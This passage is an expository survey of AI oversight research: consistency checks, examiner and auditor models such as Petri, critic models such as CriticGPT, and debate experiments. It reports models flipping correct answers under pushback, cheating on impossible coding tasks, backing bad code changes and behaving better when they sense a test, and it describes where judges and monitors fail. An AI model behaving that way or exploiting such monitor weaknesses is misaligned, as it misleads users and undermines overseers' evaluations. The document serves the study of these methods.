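A judge who relies on consistency makes two kinds of mistake, shown in the top right and bottom left of this table.

| | Replies are consistent | Replies are inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim is true** | The model knows the subject. The judge rightly accepts. | The model is unsure, slips on a side question, or gives way to pressure. The judge wrongly rejects. |
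| **Claim is false** | The model has a stable misconception or a well-prepared lie. The judge wrongly accepts. | The claim clashes with something the model gets right. The judge rightly rejects. |

Stable misconceptions may make up a larger share of mistakes as models improve. For *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models of different sizes science and trivia questions. When an answer was wrong, they sampled 15 more answers to the same question and classed the mistake as self-consistent if all 16 meant the same thing. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent mistakes, but the number of self-consistent ones stayed about the same or rose slightly.

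One detection method measures how much the sampled answers vary in meaning. Its score is the probability that it rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing scores 0.5. In tests, it scored 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent mistakes but 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

An examiner can do better than this by asking about related facts as well as repeating the question. The claim about the bridge would fail even if the model said 1931 every time. But if the model's related beliefs are wrong in the same way, as with the octahedron, more questions only produce more answers that agree with each other.

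An examiner model with different knowledge may help. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent mistake, the larger Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one in only 9.6% of cases. Tan and colleagues take this as evidence that such mistakes are mostly specific to one model. The low overlap may also be partly because the larger model could answer more of the questions correctly. Either way, the second model helps by adding its own knowledge, so the judge has to decide which model's answer to accept.

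A judge can also make the opposite mistake and reject a true answer because the model is uncertain. Suppose a model gives the right date 70% of the time and various wrong dates otherwise. If its first answer is right and the examiner asks twice more, there is a 51% chance that at least one reply will contradict it. A judge who rejects every inconsistent claim would reject about half of this model's true answers.

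### Right answers abandoned under pressure

An examiner can also cause the inconsistency it is looking for. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had models write arguments for wrong options in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. In a new session, they asked a model the question and, if it answered correctly, showed it one of these arguments and asked again. They left out any suggestion that a user disagreed, so that only the argument could change the model's answer.

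Llama-3.1-8B gave up 97.3% of its correct answers, GPT-5.1 gave up 23.4%, and Qwen3.5-35B gave up 17.5%, the lowest rate of the seven models. The experimenters had switched off extended reasoning, so these rates may be too high for models that normally reason before answering. On average, one-sentence arguments changed 48.4% of answers and ten-sentence arguments changed 50.2%. Telling a model that it had written the argument in an earlier session increased the rate for every model, by an average of 7.1 percentage points. This matters for cross-examination because examiners routinely confront a model with its own words.

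A changed answer would still be useful evidence if models gave up wrong answers much more readily than right ones, or replaced wrong answers with correct ones. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) suggests that pushback does more harm than good. In two small models, one Qwen and one Llama, pushback changed about 42% and 43% of right answers to wrong ones, but only 12.5% and 14.0% of wrong answers to right ones. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports a similar imbalance for short factual questions, where challenges that offer no new information turn right answers into wrong ones but don't correct wrong ones.

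Mentioning a wrong answer can be enough to make a model adopt it. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), one wrong answer changed a model's answer in 91.6% of cases when it had no speaker, compared with 51.3% when a named speaker gave it. Models that switched to a wrong answer then gave it an average probability of 92%, so a judge can't spot these cases by looking for low confidence. An examiner that asks "Wasn't it 1948?" may therefore lead the model to give that date and later treat it as a contradiction. The questions about the mayor and the ferry avoid this because they don't suggest a year.

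Most of these experiments put more pressure on the model than *LM vs LM*, whose questions asked for facts without arguing for another answer. Prover-verifier deliberation is closer to these experiments because the verifier challenges a particular claim, and any change of answer removes the question from the trusted group.

A control can show how much of a change in a model's answer is due to the challenge. Some models change their answers even when nobody objects, so *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) compares each conversation with a replay that leaves out the pushback. It also finds that models change their answers for different reasons. On arithmetic questions, one model recalculated under pressure and corrected itself, while another switched without recalculating. Putting a worked solution into the conversation beforehand could make a model keep its answer, whether that answer was right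 or wrong.

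## Examiner models that interview a model under test

Cohen and colleagues' examiner questions a model about one claim. An examiner can also interview a model at length to measure what it knows, how well it reasons or how it behaves. The usual alternative, a benchmark with a fixed list of questions, is cheaper and gives every model the same test.

A model may have seen a benchmark's questions in training, which is called *contamination*, and may answer them from memory. In *LLM-as-an-Interviewer*, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained two small models on the test questions of MATH, a set of competition problems. Averaged over four training mixtures, OLMoE then scored 69% on those questions and Zephyr-7B scored 42%. Versions of both models that hadn't seen the questions averaged 8%.

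A fixed list of questions also doesn't show why an answer is wrong. An examiner can ask follow-up questions to find out whether the model didn't know the formula, for example, or knew it but misread the question.

### Rewriting, hinting and following up

Kim and colleagues' examiner, usually GPT-4o, has the reference answer and a worked solution throughout. An interview has four steps:

1. The examiner rewrites a benchmark question. In MATH problems it replaces numbers with unknowns, so a cake that needs 1.5 cups of flour becomes one that needs y cups. For DepthQA, a set of science questions with long answers, it writes a new question that the same reference solution answers.
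2. It grades the reply. If the reply is wrong, it gives a hint, which must not contain the answer, and the model tries again.
3. It asks a follow-up question. After a correct MATH answer, this is about the reasoning. After repeated failure, it depends on whether the model seems to lack a concept, to have misread the question or to have miscalculated. On DepthQA it concerns facts the model left out.
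4. It writes a report with scores, types of error and a summary. In the sample reports, Llama-3.1-8B's most frequent error is misreading the question and GPT-4o's is miscalculation.

Rewriting the questions removed most of the advantage of contamination. The contaminated versions of OLMoE and Zephyr still averaged 12% and 11% on the rewritten questions, compared with 5% and 2% for the clean versions. The clean models' scores also fell, so the rewritten questions are probably harder, and some of the contaminated models' drop would have happened without memorisation.

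The rewriting instructions help to explain this, because they require the examiner to remove data that the problem can't be solved without. The cake question still has an answer in terms of y, but other questions don't. In one published interview, Llama-3.1-70B has to find the product of three whole numbers after the examiner has removed the four numbers it depends on. The model gets the right answer and attributes it to "the exact values of 104, 468, 144, and 2006". It must have got these values from a hint or remembered them from the original problem, and either would undermine its score.

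The table shows how scores on MATH changed with feedback.

| Model | Original questions | Rewritten, first attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.3% | 44.4% | 56.6% | 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 45.4% | 30.3% | 42.9% | 48.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 39.8% | 25.4% | 43.6% | 55.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.2% | 12.8% | 21.7% | 30.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.2% | 8.2% | 23.6% | 34.6% |
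| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 14.0% | 8.8% | 22.2% | 34.8% |

Llama-3.1-70B overtook Qwen2.5-Math after one hint, and Llama-3.1-8B went from fourth place to last. So the interview measures how well a model uses feedback, which the original test doesn't. The gains don't depend on the missing numbers, since scores also rose on reasoning questions from another benchmark, MINT, which Kim and colleagues did not rewrite. DeepSeek-Math went from 15.5% to 50.9% and GPT-4o from 75.3% to 85.8%. But part of any such gain may come simply from the model learning that its first answer was wrong.

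### Choosing the next question

*JudgeAgent* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier systems. In Language-Model-as-an-Examiner (Bai and colleagues, 2023), a model writes questions on topics from Google Trends categories instead of taking them from a benchmark. In KIEval (Yu and colleagues, 2024), the examiner holds a conversation about a subject and bases its follow-up questions on the replies. Kim and colleagues report that, at the same model prices, an evaluation costs about 13 cents with KIEval, 7 cents with their own interviews, and 1 cent when a model grades a single answer.

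Shi and colleagues object that earlier interviews often revolve around one question, rely on the examiner's own knowledge, and don't match the difficulty to the model under test. Their examiner starts with a batch of three benchmark questions, then retrieves related passages from the benchmark's reference texts and writes new questions from them, for up to three rounds. A correct answer earns 1 point if the question is easy, 1.5 if it is medium and 2 if it is hard. The next question is easy if the average so far is at most 0.5, medium if it is at most 1, and hard if it is higher. This keeps the examiner from asking a weak model only questions it fails, which would show that the model is weak but not which questions it can answer.

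### A right answer with a wrong explanation

An invented interview shows how much the grade depends on the scoring rule. One pipe fills a tank in 3 hours and another in 6. The examiner asks how long they take together, and the model correctly answers 2 hours. Asked to explain, it says that 6 divided by 3 is 2. The examiner changes the times to 10 and 15 hours, and the model answers 1.5 hours. The examiner then suggests working out how much of the tank each pipe fills in an hour. The model adds 1/10 and 1/15, gets 1/6 and correctly answers 6 hours.

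| Scoring rule | Grade |
|---|---|
| Final answer to the original question | 1 out of 1 |
| Kim and colleagues' accuracy on follow-ups after a correct answer | 0 out of 1 for the explanation |
| Shi and colleagues' average, if both questions count as medium | 0.75, so the next question is medium instead of hard |
| Answer and explanation must both be right | Fail |
| Final answers, with one hint allowed | 2 out of 2 |

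A longer benchmark would also show that this model fails, because dividing the two times rarely gives the right answer. But the benchmark would only record wrong answers, while the interview reveals the model's faulty method and shows that one hint is enough to correct it.

In Kim and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on follow-up questions depended on the model and the original questions. After a correct MATH answer, GPT-4o got 99% of the follow-ups right and DeepSeek-Math got 82%. After a correct MINT answer, GPT-4o got 96% right and DeepSeek-Math got only 42%.

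These figures depend on the examiner detecting bad explanations. Later in the published interview, GPT-4o gives Llama-3.1-70B the problem of finding three whole numbers from ab = 52, ac = 234 and bc = 72. Llama simplifies 234/52 to 9/4 instead of 9/2. This gives b² = 32, but it writes b = 4 anyway, presumably because it already has the answer. GPT-4o calls the explanation "generally correct" and criticizes it for multiplying b by 2, a step that isn't in the published explanation. Llama's revised explanation has the same wrong fraction.

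### Interviews about behaviour

Examiners can also test how a model behaves, for example whether it deceives users. With Anthropic's open-source tool *Petri* (2025), a researcher writes a short *seed instruction*, such as to pose as a user near the start of a manic episode and see whether the model supports the user's destructive plans. The examiner, which Anthropic calls the auditor, then plays the user and invents any documents, tools and tool results the scenario needs. If the model refuses, the examiner can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it on dozens of dimensions, such as deception of the user.

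Petri's examiner can go back and try again, which helps it find failures but makes it harder to measure how common they are, since a model may fail only on the examiner's fifth try. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) therefore turns this ability off and limits the examiner to 30 turns per examination.

Anthropic's early examiner models often asked leading questions. One kind of test is meant to show whether a model that finds evidence of wrongdoing at a company will report it on its own initiative. The examiner would ask "Are there any authorities that should know?", which instead tested whether the model would follow a hint.

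Models may also behave better because they realise they are being tested. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) rewrote the seed instructions and added a filter that makes the examiner redo implausible messages. Together, these changes reduced how often Claude models mentioned being tested by a median of 47%. But the more realistic scenarios hid the opportunities for misconduct among ordinary material, and some models missed them, so a low misconduct score could mean that the model did not notice the opportunities.

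Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and UK AISI uses it to test whether models sabotage AI research. In 2026 Anthropic transferred the tool to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that its results would be independent of any AI developer. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes an add-on that runs the examination inside real coding software such as Claude Code, so the examiner no longer invents the model's instructions and tools.

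### Whether another examiner would agree

In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) measured how much scores depend on the examiner. Their tool, SimpleAudit, runs conversations on a fixed set of scenarios, and a judge grades each for safety from 0 to 100. They used different examiners and judges to test ordinary Qwen3.5 models of three sizes, along with versions altered to remove the tendency to refuse.

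*Partial η²* is the variation in scores due to one factor, divided by the sum of that variation and the variation that no factor explains. The reported values were 0.52 for the model under test, 0.28 for the examiner and 0.25 for the judge. The model under test had the largest effect, but the examiner's effect was also large. A harsh judge tends to lower every model's score, so much of the judge's effect cancels out when comparing models, but the examiner's effect doesn't, because different examiners change the gaps between models.

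With GPT-5 as the examiner, all the ordinary models scored so low that the differences between them nearly disappeared. Gautam and colleagues conclude that an examiner can be too strong for ranking models and should roughly match them in ability. That is sensible when choosing a model for ordinary users. If the concern is determined attackers, though, the finding that all the models fail under pressure may be more useful than a ranking.

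Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, found even larger effects with Petri. They scored how much Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash cheated on impossible coding tasks, on a scale from 1 to 10. With Grok 4.5 as examiner, the two models averaged 4.8 and 3.9, but with GPT-5.6 Sol as examiner, both scored near the bottom of the scale. Giving the Grok examiner real code to make its scenarios more realistic lowered the averages to 1.3 and 1.8. Giving examiners transcripts of the tested model's attempts at a related benchmark raised scores for every pairing of examiner and tested model, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of this increase remained when the examiner saw only the benchmark's abstract, so the examiner had probably learned how to set up a tempting task rather than what that particular model tends to do.

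These choices can also affect which model looks better. In tests of whether the models would support a bad code change under pressure, giving GPT-5.6 Sol the real code lowered DeepSeek's scores and raised Grok's. Each condition had 20 conversations, so the sizes of these shifts are uncertain.

Judges agree more easily when they grade the same replies. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations, three judges ranked the models almost identically, with rank correlations of at least 0.98. This is weak evidence that examiners would agree, because each examiner produces different conversations to grade.

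### Repeated interviews and favouritism

Kim and colleagues ran each interview five times. On DepthQA, the standard deviation of the scores fell from 2.4 percentage points at the first attempt to 0.8 at the fifth. On MATH it rose from 3.6 to 7.0, and on the harder MATH problems from 5.3 to 13.3, because models occasionally solved one after a hint. They call the method robust in most cases, but a judge is most likely to need an examiner on hard problems.

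For ordinary models in SimpleAudit, a scenario's score from a single run typically differed by 8.3 points from its average over ten runs. Gautam and colleagues report that this gap shrinks to 0.9 points with nine runs and conclude that ten are enough. But those nine runs are part of the ten, so their average has to be close to the ten-run average. If the runs vary independently, the averages of two new sets of ten would typically differ by about 4 points per scenario. Averaging over many scenarios reduces this difference, so ten runs may still be enough to detect large differences between models.

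An examiner could favour its own model family by asking it easier questions or by grading it more generously. Most studies find little favouritism:

- Of three models that Kim and colleagues used in both roles, only Llama-3.1-70B gave itself higher scores than other examiners did. The difference was small and barely affected the rankings. On follow-up questions it also gave other models high scores, so it may simply have asked easier questions.
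- Anthropic tried all 25 combinations of five examiners and five judges in the first Petri study and found slight evidence that some judges favour their own family.
- In *Hy-MultiTurn*, judges gave their own family an extra 0.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

Anthropic used several examiners and had every judge grade all their transcripts. This is a good precaution because it helps distinguish whether a model scored well because the questions were easy or because the grading was generous.

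### Hints that give away the answer

Kim and colleagues checked samples of the examiners' work by hand. They counted feedback as acceptable only if it suited the model's reply, didn't contradict the reference solution and didn't directly reveal the answer.

| Examiner | Acceptable rewritten questions | Acceptable feedback | Acceptable follow-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.5% | 85.8% | 93.8% |
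| Llama-3.1-70B | 84% | 73.5% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% | 58.1% | 62% |

GPT-4o gave the answer away in at most 14.2% of the sampled feedback, and probably much less often. The main faults reported were different, such as criticising correct work or treating the reference solution as the only valid method. But a hint can reveal most of the solution without stating the answer, and these figures don't include such hints.

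This is a bigger problem for Shi and colleagues, who use improvement after feedback as evidence that their examiner correctly identifies a model's weaknesses. After the interview, the examiner writes suggestions and the model answers the original questions again. On medical exam questions, GPT-4.1 improved from 85.0% to 92.4%, even though the examiner was also GPT-4.1. The examiner had seen the model's results and could draw on reference texts, so its suggestions may have pointed towards particular answers. A fairer test would use new questions on the same topics. The suggestions also made some answers worse. When asked about news articles, Qwen3 went from wrong to right on 17.5% of the questions, but from right to wrong on 11.1%.

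### Examiners that know less than the model

Kim and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B suggest that a weak examiner struggles even when given the worked solution. Judging conversations is also difficult for small models. In Gautam and colleagues' tests, a judge with 4 billion parameters gave a mild or passing grade to 44% of the conversations that GPT-5 rated as serious failures. The share was about 10% for two larger judges, and GPT-5's own repeated grades differed this much in 4% of cases.

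There is much less evidence about examiners that have no answer key and are weaker than the model they question. Gautam and colleagues excluded examiners smaller than the model under test because they considered them unreliable. That is reasonable for choosing between small models today, but people who want to assess a model more capable than any trusted examiner will have to use a weaker one.

An examiner may accept claims it should check. Ren and colleagues describe a solution in which a model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime, when the number was in fact 23² × 1867. A human expert found the error by doing the arithmetic, but the model auditing the solution accepted the claim. An examiner could have exposed the error by asking for the remainder after division by 23, but only if it had a reason to try 23. A short program that tried every possible divisor would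 have been more useful here than an interview.

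## Experiments that give human evaluators written critiques

Someone who can't find an error may still recognise it when a critic points it out, as the guesthouse judge could with the three bookings. Researchers have tested this by giving people model-written critiques and counting the flaws they then report.

### Flaws planted in summaries

Saunders and colleagues gave people a passage, a question about it and a summary that answered the question, and asked them to list as many faults in the summary as they could. Some people also saw up to eight critiques written by a model, each with the model's estimate of how helpful it was, and could adopt, edit or ignore them. A typical critique is that a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom without mentioning that the kingdom is in a video game.

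With written critiques, people found about 50% more faults in roughly the same time. Most of the additional faults were minor, but people also found more major ones. They criticised 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% without critiques, and the average rating they gave fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

These figures don't prove that the critiques improved anyone's judgement, because a person who reads eight criticisms of a good summary may accept an invalid one. To check this, Saunders and colleagues had people write deliberately misleading summaries, each with a flaw that would be hard to notice, and describe the flaw. The writers later checked whether other people had found it and whether any other criticisms those people made were valid.

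| Misleading summaries | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Invalid criticisms per summary (implied by the two rows above) | 0.23 | 0.39 |

The first row is good evidence that the critiques helped people find real flaws, although people still missed more than half of the planted ones. The second row suggests that they didn't become much less careful about what they accepted. But they made more criticisms, so the number of invalid ones rose by about 70%. That did little harm here because every misleading summary deserved criticism. With a sound summary, an invalid criticism could lead the judge to reject a good answer.

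### Bugs in code

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to programs written by ChatGPT. They trained CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family, on people's ratings of critiques, and tested it on two kinds of bug:

- **Planted bugs.** Contractors edited subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one. They also had instructions to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
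- **Natural bugs.** ChatGPT had made these mistakes itself, and a contractor had caught them during ordinary rating work.

The natural bugs were less severe and easier for people to find. They also exclude any bug the original contractor missed, which is the kind a judge most needs a critic to catch.

The human reviewers typically had five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on each review and could run the code. Other contractors then compared critiques without knowing the source of each one. They preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons on natural bugs and more than 80% on planted bugs. CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than the human reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because the reviewers wrote shorter critiques, and partly because they didn't know the software libraries involved. CriticGPT also had an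 advantage because the planted bugs resembled most of its training data.

Preference is a rough measure of a critique's quality, because contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better. They agreed much more when they had a description of a known bug to look for. OpenAI announced in *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". This figure is probably the 60.4% reported by McAleese and colleagues, which is how often contractors preferred the critiques of people who had help. It doesn't show that those people judged more programs correctly.

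CriticGPT also raised false or trivial objections more often than people did. In one example, ChatGPT wrote a function that was supposed to open only files in a folder called "/safedir". The function only checked whether a file's location began with those characters, so it would also open files in a folder called "/safedir-old". CriticGPT correctly objected that similar folder names could defeat the check. But it also warned that opening files as read-only could create vulnerabilities, even though the function only needed to read them. Both warnings had the same confident tone, so tone wouldn't help a judge who doesn't know Python tell which one was valid.

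When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, they often deleted comments but seldom added any. The edited critiques contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's unedited ones, and were much more comprehensive than the ones contractors wrote without it.

### More bugs or fewer false alarms

A longer critique is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include false objections. McAleese and colleagues controlled the length by generating 28 critiques of each program and predicting how people would rate them. To each predicted rating they added a bonus for every passage the critique commented on, then chose the critique with the highest total. A larger bonus gave longer critiques, which caught more bugs and raised more false alarms. They didn't know what size of bonus would be best for training.

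A hypothetical example shows why this is hard to decide. A critic reviews 100 programs, 20 of which have a serious bug. The judge believes every correct bug report and one in ten false alarms. Each false alarm is about a different program with no serious bug.

| Length of critiques | Bugs caught (of 20) | False alarms about sound programs | Sound programs rejected | Wrong verdicts in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
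| Short | 10 | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Medium | 15 | 40 | 4 | 9 |
| Long | 18 | 120 | 12 | 14 |

The long critiques catch the most bugs but lead to the most wrong verdicts. If the judge believed only one false alarm in 40, the long critiques would lead to the fewest wrong verdicts, with 5 compared with 6 for the medium-length ones. So the best length depends on how well the judge recognises false alarms, which a count of the bugs found doesn't measure.

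The same uncertainty affects another CriticGPT result. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers, mostly non-code, that a contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who had no critique gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. CriticGPT probably found real mistakes that the first rater had missed. But it had also selected the answers it judged worst, and some reviewers may have believed false objections. Without an answer key, nobody can tell how much each of these contributed to the difference.

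### From finding flaws to choosing the right answer

Saunders and colleagues and McAleese and colleagues both tried to measure verdicts directly, with much weaker results.

Saunders and colleagues asked people to choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with the combined judgement of five people who had no help. Critiques written by people improved accuracy, but the improvement from a model's critiques was small enough to be due to chance. This comparison may have hidden some of the benefit, because someone who used a critique to find a flaw that the five had missed could be marked wrong.

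McAleese and colleagues used a better standard of correctness, which was whether a program passed a set of tests. For each of several difficult competition problems, they paired a program that passed with one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose the correct program, and could read critiques of both but couldn't run any code. McAleese and colleagues report "broadly negative results", since the critiques produced no significant improvement. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve such hard problems, but the critic got only one attempt to find the bug and usually failed. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether people could use a good critique of a solution to a hard problem.

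A more recent study, *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), had people assess a model's answers and then a model's critiques of answers. On mathematics questions from the Chinese university entrance exam, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, got 46.1% right, and people who worked alone did worse. People were right 53.1% of the time when they critiqued the model's answers and 56.3% when they assessed critiques. These results are encouraging because they measure final answers instead of flaws found. But the percentages are consistent with a sample of 128 judgements, which would make the last gain only four more correct answers. Qwen2.5-7B is also far weaker than today's leading models, so its mistakes may have been unusually easy to spot.

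### Convincing errors in fact-checking

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest measurements of how a model's written help affects people's verdicts. The study asked 80 people, in five groups of 16, to decide whether claims were true or false. The claims were written to fool readers, and half were false. Each group saw different evidence. One group read GPT-3.5's verdict on each claim and its explanation, which resembles open consultancy without questions from the judge. GPT-3.5 based its explanations on ten Wikipedia passages, and its verdicts were right for 78% of the claims.

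| What people saw | Accuracy when GPT-3.5's explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people were right 74% of the time with explanations and 73% with passages, but they took 1.0 minutes per claim with explanations and 2.5 with passages. The kinds of mistakes they made differed greatly, however. When an explanation was wrong, people who read it did worse than people who saw no evidence. They also spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they apparently didn't notice anything was wrong.

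Someone who always agreed with GPT-3.5 would have scored about 78%, slightly better than the people who read its explanations and decided for themselves. They corrected some of its errors but rejected a larger number of its correct answers.

When people did recognize that an explanation was wrong, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself. For example, one claim was that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. GPT-3.5 called it false, but its explanation gave the same places of death and burial. A more capable model would contradict itself less often, so its wrong explanations might be harder to detect.

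Si and colleagues tried to reduce this reliance by showing people two explanations side by side, one arguing that a claim was true and the other that it was false. This is close to a one-round debate, although neither side could reply. Adding the second explanation raised accuracy from 35% to 56% on the claims GPT-3.5 had got wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on those it had got right. Combining these figures gives an overall accuracy of about 69%, which is lower than with a single explanation.

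One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for games won. The debater defending the claim repeated that he was third, and the debater opposing it said he was fifth. Both claimed to rely on Wikipedia. A reader who couldn't see the passages had no good way to choose between them, even though the opposing debater had found the exact error.

In other cases, GPT-3.5 failed to argue for the false side, and about 27% of people's explanations for their decisions mentioned that both arguments supported the same conclusion. A debater that could always defend its assigned side would remove this clue.

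Adding the original passages to GPT-3.5's explanation did little to help. People who saw both spent slightly longer on each claim than people who saw only the passages, but were right less often when the explanation was wrong. With 16 people in each group, that difference in accuracy could be due to chance.

### Critics in everyday code review

Programmers now routinely use critics, mostly to review *pull requests* (proposed changes to a shared program). Studies of this practice measure different things, and few measure whether reviewers catch more of the serious bugs.

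In a controlled experiment reported in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 developers reviewed code either unaided or starting from an automated review. With ChatGPT's reviews, the developers found a larger number of minor problems but not of severe ones. They saved no time and were no more confident, and even a simulated review of excellent quality didn't make them faster. They concentrated on the lines that the automated review mentioned, which is useful if it has found the serious bug but may make them less likely to notice one elsewhere.

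Models and people also tend to notice different problems. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT's reviews of 179 pull requests with reviews that people had already done. ChatGPT suggested only 10% of the improvements that people had suggested. It also raised many new issues, about 40% of which were meaningful. A critic like this could add to a human review but couldn't replace it, and someone would have to filter out the other 60%.

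*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a benchmark of code-review agents, cites a study of 4,335 industry pull requests. Developers acted on many of the automated comments but complained of faulty and irrelevant ones, and pull requests took longer to close on average. Sorting the useful comments from the rest may be one reason for the delay. It might also come from fixing real problems, in which case it could be worthwhile.

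Developers may like automated reviews whether or not the reviews improve accuracy. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at WirelessCar, a Swedish company, tried one tool that reviewed the code upfront and another that waited for questions. They generally preferred the upfront review, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

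OpenAI's reports on its automated code reviewer also mainly describe how it is used. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) argue that models produce code faster than people can thoroughly check it, and present automated review as one safeguard among several. Trębacz said in a 2025 talk of the same title that the reviewer examines every internal pull request and that over 80% of developers' reactions are positive. According to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), developers at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, and the company accepted missing more bugs in order to have fewer false alarms.

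These figures suggest developers find the tool useful, but they don't measure how many bugs it misses. Developers can react only to comments the tool makes, so a serious bug that it overlooks doesn't lower either percentage. Developers may also change harmless code because a comment sounds convincing. Trębacz names over-reliance by developers as a new risk. Another risk is that the same model writes and reviews code, so it may overlook the kinds of mistake it tends to make.

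A small test in scientific peer review raises a similar concern. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, had four people assess a critique by ChatGPT-5.1 of a single borderline paper. All four found this easier than ordinary reviewing, and two chose to consult the paper. A reviewer who reads only the critique cannot notice a flaw that it leaves out. The test shows only that the procedure is feasible, since it covered one paper and did not measure whether the verdict was right.

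## Debate experiments in which the judge cannot see the evidence

In a debate, a second model can supply what the first left out. Most early experiments tested this by hiding the evidence from the judge. In the usual design, two debaters read a story of several thousand words and argue for different answers to a question about it. The judge sees only their arguments and the passages they quote, and software checks the quotations against the story.

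Hiding the story from the judge simulates a gap in expertise. In 2018 Irving and colleagues wanted debaters that were more capable than the judge, but models were still worse than people at most tasks, so they gave the debaters more information instead. Fiction suits this purpose because a judge can't know an obscure plot in advance. The judge can also be as capable as the debaters, which lets researchers use the best available model in both roles. But the design leaves out the harder part of expertise, because these judges could easily understand the evidence if they could read it.

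### A few pixels of a handwritten digit

Irving and colleagues began with images of white handwritten digits on black backgrounds. Their judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from four or six random white pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image and each named a digit, one truthfully and one falsely. They took turns revealing one white pixel at a time, and the judge picked whichever of the two digits fitted the revealed pixels better. Another version was easier for the liar, who didn't name a digit and won if the judge picked any wrong one.

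| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar names no digit | Debate, liar names a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The last column makes the gain look larger because the judge chooses between two digits there, but among ten when alone. It also makes the gain harder to achieve, because the honest debater had to win nine separate games for each image, one against each wrong digit. In the middle column the judge chooses among all ten digits, and debate still helps by 11.5 to 15 points.

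The debaters were search programs that tested thousands of continuations on the judge before each move, so they probably played closer to optimally than any language model does. Most of the successful lies involved the digits 8 and 9, such as passing off a 5 as an 8. An honest debater could refute that lie by revealing a black pixel where an 8 would be white, but the rules allowed debaters to reveal only white pixels. An honest debater can therefore lose despite near-perfect play if the rules exclude the decisive evidence.

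Irving and colleagues also played an informal version with people. The debaters argue over whether a photo hidden from the judge shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel. Suppose Alice truthfully says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye, and Bob replies that it is a blade of grass. Alice points out that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, so Bob needs another lie that fits. Irving and colleagues found lying extremely difficult, but published no counts.

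### Two experiments that found no benefit

Most of the later experiments use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. In one story an alien ship carries off a group of people, and the question is what the ship is mainly concerned with. The correct answer is delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer replaces the masters with bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer argued that the masters were probably bounty hunters, since they wanted their captives undamaged. The other side replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

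For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about stories, and to pick up to three short excerpts in support. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times larger if that answer was wrong. The 194 judges could look at the story for only 90 seconds. Some saw nothing else, some also saw the excerpts, and some also saw both the excerpts and the arguments.

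Across the paper's three groups of questions, judges were right 63% to 70% of the time with the story alone, 72% to 74% with excerpts, and 68% to 72% with excerpts and arguments. The excerpts improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not and may have slightly reduced it. Of 91 judges who answered a survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them as misleading.

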